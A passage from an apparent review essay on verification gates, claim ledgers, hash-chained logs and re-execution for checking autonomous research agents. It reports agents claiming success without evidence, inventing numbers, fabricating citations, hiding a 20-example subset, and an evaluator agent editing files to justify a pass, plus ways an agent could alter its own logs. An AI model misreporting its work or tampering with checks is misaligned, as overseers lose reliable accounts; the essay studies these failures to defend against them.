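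The simulation program could return 0, the exit code for success, after a fatal error in its input. The program that prepared each agent's workspace would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified the files. Activity files could make a blocked or dead session look active.

Kim therefore made it a rule to judge success from the output itself. In the fine-tuning task, that means checking that the checkpoint loads and that the metric file covers the whole test set, instead of relying on the line "training complete". Even a file can mislead, because it may be left over from an earlier job or the agent may have typed its contents, so the record also has to connect the file to the job that produced it.

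### Ledgers and gates

A claim ledger makes that connection by giving each number the agent is going to report an entry that lists the run, its configuration and the output file. For each output, the record format in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) includes the identifier of the run that produced it, a hash of its content, the run's expected parameters, and the hash of any version the output replaced.

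A verification gate checks such evidence before a claim can enter the report. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, puts one gate before each task and another after it:

1. The agent proposes a contract that lists the run identifier, metrics, output files and final status that would prove success.
2. Three reviewing agents check the contract before anything runs. They reject missing fields, empty file lists and placeholders such as "TBD".
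3. The task runs and logs its results to MLflow, an open-source program for tracking machine-learning experiments.
4. A program asks MLflow whether the run exists, whether it finished and whether every required file is there. If the contract requires particular metrics, the program also checks that each is within the agreed range.
5. A claim that passes enters the ledger and the report. A claim that fails goes back for repair, with at most two attempts per stage.

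Chen tried this on eight short tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When prompts only told the agent to reflect on and criticise its work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, but MLflow contained no evidence for any of them. With both gates, seven tasks had evidence and the first gate blocked the eighth. With only the second gate, five tasks passed according to one of Chen's tables and six according to another.

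The difference between zero and seven is less informative than it looks. Logging to MLflow was optional in the version without gates, so missing evidence doesn't prove that the agent did no work. Chen also measured false claims with the same kind of query that the second gate uses, so a system with that gate was almost certain to score well. The task that the first gate blocked had passed when only the second gate was active.

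Chen ran each task once per version and argues that this is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. But an agent may behave differently on another attempt. The experiment shows that gates can add little time (all eight tasks took 26 minutes with them and 24 without), but not how many false reports they would prevent in ordinary work.

A gate also catches only the errors that its contract rules out. Chen's example contract accepts any validation loss between 0 and 5, and a similarly loose rule for accuracy would accept 84.1% whether or not it was correct. Chen notes that an agent can't fake a run identifier without logging to MLflow, but an agent that writes the logging code can store an invented accuracy under a genuine identifier.

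*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at Google, that links each number in a draft to a line of the experiment log. A program then compares the two. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed. Because the program allows a difference of 5%, it would accept a log line with the baseline's 82.0% as support for a claim of 84.1%. A check for this task would need to match the number to the precision reported.

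### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A gate can't detect a false claim if the agent can edit the evidence to match it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer and keeps a log that the agent has no tool for writing to. The application adds a line to the log for each of the agent's actions, recording the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and a hash of each file the action read or wrote.

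The application can't track what a script does while the agent runs it, so it compares the project folder before and after. It labels a link between an action and a file "observed" if the evidence is clear, "inferred" if another action could have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the agent's own statement. If a file changes after the agent cites it, the application marks the citation as out of date.

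This separation is incomplete. The log is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with the user's permissions, so an ordinary command might still alter it. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. In *Soei* (2026), each event's hash also depends on the one before:

hashᵢ = SHA-256(hashᵢ₋₁ followed by eventᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard method for computing a hash. Changing an exit code from 1 to 0 in the fifth event would change that event's hash and break every later link in the hash chain. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the hashes.

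*Assay* (2026) addresses this by signing every line with a secret key. In a supervised set-up, the program that runs the agent's tools keeps this key hidden from the agent. Another solution is to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. The agent recorder presented in *NovaFabric* (2026) did not yet support this, and the paper states that the recorder's ledger proves internal consistency but not "independent witness".

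Brueckner and colleagues also compared what users receive at the end of a project. On 20 research prompts, K-Dense BYOK always delivered a record of the software environment, while Anthropic's Claude Science, running the same model, never did. The researchers work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK and scored the results themselves. They acknowledge that Claude Science may keep such a record inside the application. Their protected log does not capture library versions or random seeds, and the agent wrote the environment records used in the comparison.

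### Running the work again

Re-execution tests whether the submitted code produces the reported result. Meng and colleagues reran the code behind 60 papers, 12 from each of five automated research systems. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported score in all 12 papers by their own system, but in only five of 12 for each of the two worst systems. One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, but its submitted code scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment, so a ledger linking the score to its run would have exposed the mismatch.

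Other failures had more ordinary causes, such as missing helper files. A paper could also be inaccurate even when its score matched. One paper by Google's system described a search guided by a language model, but its code used a fixed routing procedure and no language model.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator on Claude Code that reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code and tries to reproduce the results. They tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Agents produced 20 of the projects and people produced ten. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that the reviewers missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it couldn't see or run the code.

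In one project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, and the agent did not mention this in its report. The human reviewer missed the problem. In another project, a reviewer noticed that a value presented as the result for a whole task came from only one part of it. The evaluator had missed this error.

These results probably make the evaluator look somewhat better than it is. Three of the researchers acted as the human reviewers, one per project. The evaluator ran three times, and a check counted as failed if any run failed it, which finds more problems but also produces more false alarms. In early trials, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored them with version control.

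An auditor can also check claims against the records without rerunning anything. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inflated 25 of 50 claims and asked an audit agent to identify the inflated ones from the records. Audits of two other systems' records were less accurate. Better-organised records may explain the difference, but the other two audits used a different type of auditor.

### Deciding which results to keep

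In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) describe a record system they developed for the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Their agents adapted methods from 30 research papers to one of the company's recommendation models, trying each over several rounds. For 22 methods, the last round produced a worse result than an earlier one, so saving only the final version would have lost the best result.

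The system groups the rounds that tested the same change. It excludes a round if the code did not make the intended change, the job did not finish, or the comparison broke the evaluation rules. It then decides whether the remaining evidence supports a claim, and under what conditions. In an audit of 14 candidate claims, it kept eight as useful changes and one as a warning. It withheld the other five because the evidence was insufficient or had several possible explanations. All 34 source files behind the nine records it kept matched their stored hashes.

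Matching hashes show that the files have not changed since they were stored, but not that the system judged the claims correctly. The same model, GLM-5.2, did the work and checked it, and may overlook the same errors in both roles. At one stage, checking raised the share of code that met the requirements for observable output from 67% to 100%, while the share that matched the proposed change rose only from 50% to 52%.

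Old records were also difficult to reuse. In 64 test cases, the system made four recommendations to apply a record to a new model, and only one matched the reference assessment.

### Rules drawn from real failures

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogue 28 incidents from four Earth-science agent systems that their group built. Several led to specific checks:

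- After failed downloads, agents filled variables with random numbers and named them like climate-model output. A code checker now stops any run that does this.
- In one literature review, 7 of 21 cited article identifiers had never appeared in the agent's search results. The system now compares each identifier with the sources the agent retrieved.
- One agent retrieved the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing from it. An agent with at least three retrievals and no derived statistics now fails the run.

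In another incident, the system answered a request for the whole year with an existing file that covered only June to August, and reported success. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose a delivery manifest, which lists what the agent requested, what it received and what is missing. For a fine-tuning job, the manifest could list the number of examples in the test set alongside the number the evaluation scored. This would have shown that the correlation was based on only 20 examples.

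The catalogue can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers included only incidents that somebody had noticed and documented.

### A minimal record for the fine-tuning task

One of the four histories behind "done, 84.1%" was a sound run, so the record has three faulty reports to expose. Six fields cover most of what the engineer needs:

| Field | Who writes it | One seed reported as three | Test data in the training set | Invented number |
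|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: number of seeds, metric, data splits | engineer, before the run | gives the number of seeds to expect | misses | misses |
| Every job launched, with its times and exit code | harness | exposes | misses | exposes if no evaluation ran |
| Code version, settings and seed at launch | harness | exposes if seeds are missing | exposes if someone reads the code | exposes if someone reads the code |
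| Hashes of the data files each job opened and of the examples in them | harness | misses | exposes exact copies | misses |
| Test score of each checkpoint | separate evaluation program | exposes | misses | exposes |
| Claim: value, formula and job identifiers | agent, then checked by the harness | exposes | misses | exposes |

In the sound run, the agent claims a mean of 84.1% and lists three jobs. The harness looks up their scores, calculates (83.6 + 84.5 + 84.2)/3 = 84.1, and accepts the claim. If only one seed finished and it scored 84.1%, the score matches the claim, but the harness finds one score where the plan requires three. If the agent invented the number, the harness finds either no score or a different one recorded by the evaluation program.

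Leaked test data is harder to detect, because the jobs, scores and arithmetic are all in order. Comparing hashes of individual examples finds exact copies but misses reworded ones. Keeping the test set where the agent can't reach it is safer, but this doesn't help if the agent can download the same examples from the web.

The harness should log every launch, including jobs that the agent leaves out of its claim. Otherwise, an agent could train with 20 seeds and report only the best three. The harness should also hash the code file just before each run, to catch changes like the one the linter made in the overnight training loop.

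### Formats, storage and access

Brueckner and colleagues cite a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record. Two general standards cover part of the problem. W3C PROV describes which activity produced a file and from what inputs, and RO-Crate packages such descriptions with the data and code. A small team can start with a text file with one structured event per line, as *Assay* does, and convert it later.

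Checkpoints take up much more space than text logs. A model with four billion parameters needs about 8 GB at two bytes per parameter. K-Dense BYOK doesn't hash files above 512 MB, so it would record only the size and time of the checkpoint, the engineer's most important file. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes whatever the size of the file, so an engineer can hash every checkpoint and keep only those behind reported results. But nobody can re-evaluate a deleted checkpoint from its hash. Kim made a similar compromise by publishing the simulation files behind the main results and offering the remaining several gigabytes on request.

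Logs can also contain personal data, passwords and licensed material. *Soei* stores hashes instead of file contents, which protects privacy, but an auditor cannot read anything the owner has deleted. Kim published hashes of the crystal files because part of the database came from a licensed source. Anyone with the same files can confirm that they match the hashes.

Hashes can also help when a log contains trade secrets. Before the main experiment, Kim published a hash that committed the project to its analysis plan and answer key. A company could similarly publish the hash of a training log on the day of the run and later show the log to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator could then confirm that the company had not changed the log since publishing the hash. Everyone else would still depend on the evaluator's account, which the company might redact, as Anthropic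 did with METR's.

### When the record is right and the conclusion is wrong

A trustworthy record proves that a particular program ran on particular files and produced a particular result, but not that the experiment was the right one. In Kim's main experiment, sixteen agents ran Claude Opus 5, and eight of them had to pass enforced checks, including a fresh run of their main calculation. All eight reproduced their result, compared with one of the eight without enforced checks.

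Fifteen of the sixteen agents picked the same material as the best, based on a faulty database entry. The real crystal has charged molecules between its layers, but they were missing from the entry, so the space they fill looked like extra room for methane. The agents' results agreed closely, at about 207 units of methane, because they had all simulated the same incomplete structure. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined the entry. Repeated runs of a fine-tuning job could likewise agree on a wrong result if they all used the same incorrect test labels.

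Kuznetsov and colleagues also point out that re-executing a program reproduces its bugs along with its results. In one incident they describe, a system took a climate model's forecast, subtracted a baseline derived from observations, and treated the difference as climate change. Part of that difference was the model's bias. Both datasets were sound, and only an external review caught the error.

Claims about causes need further experiments. The system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) linked claims to evidence more reliably than three others, but establishing which component of a method had produced an improvement still took separate checks. If an agent credits its 84.1% to a new data filter, the engineer needs a comparable run without the filter to check this.

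Records can still help an expert find a mistaken assumption. At least ten of Kim's agents noted that the winning material looked unusual, for instance because of its exposed copper atoms, but took this to explain its performance. One calculated that the structure had an unbalanced charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.
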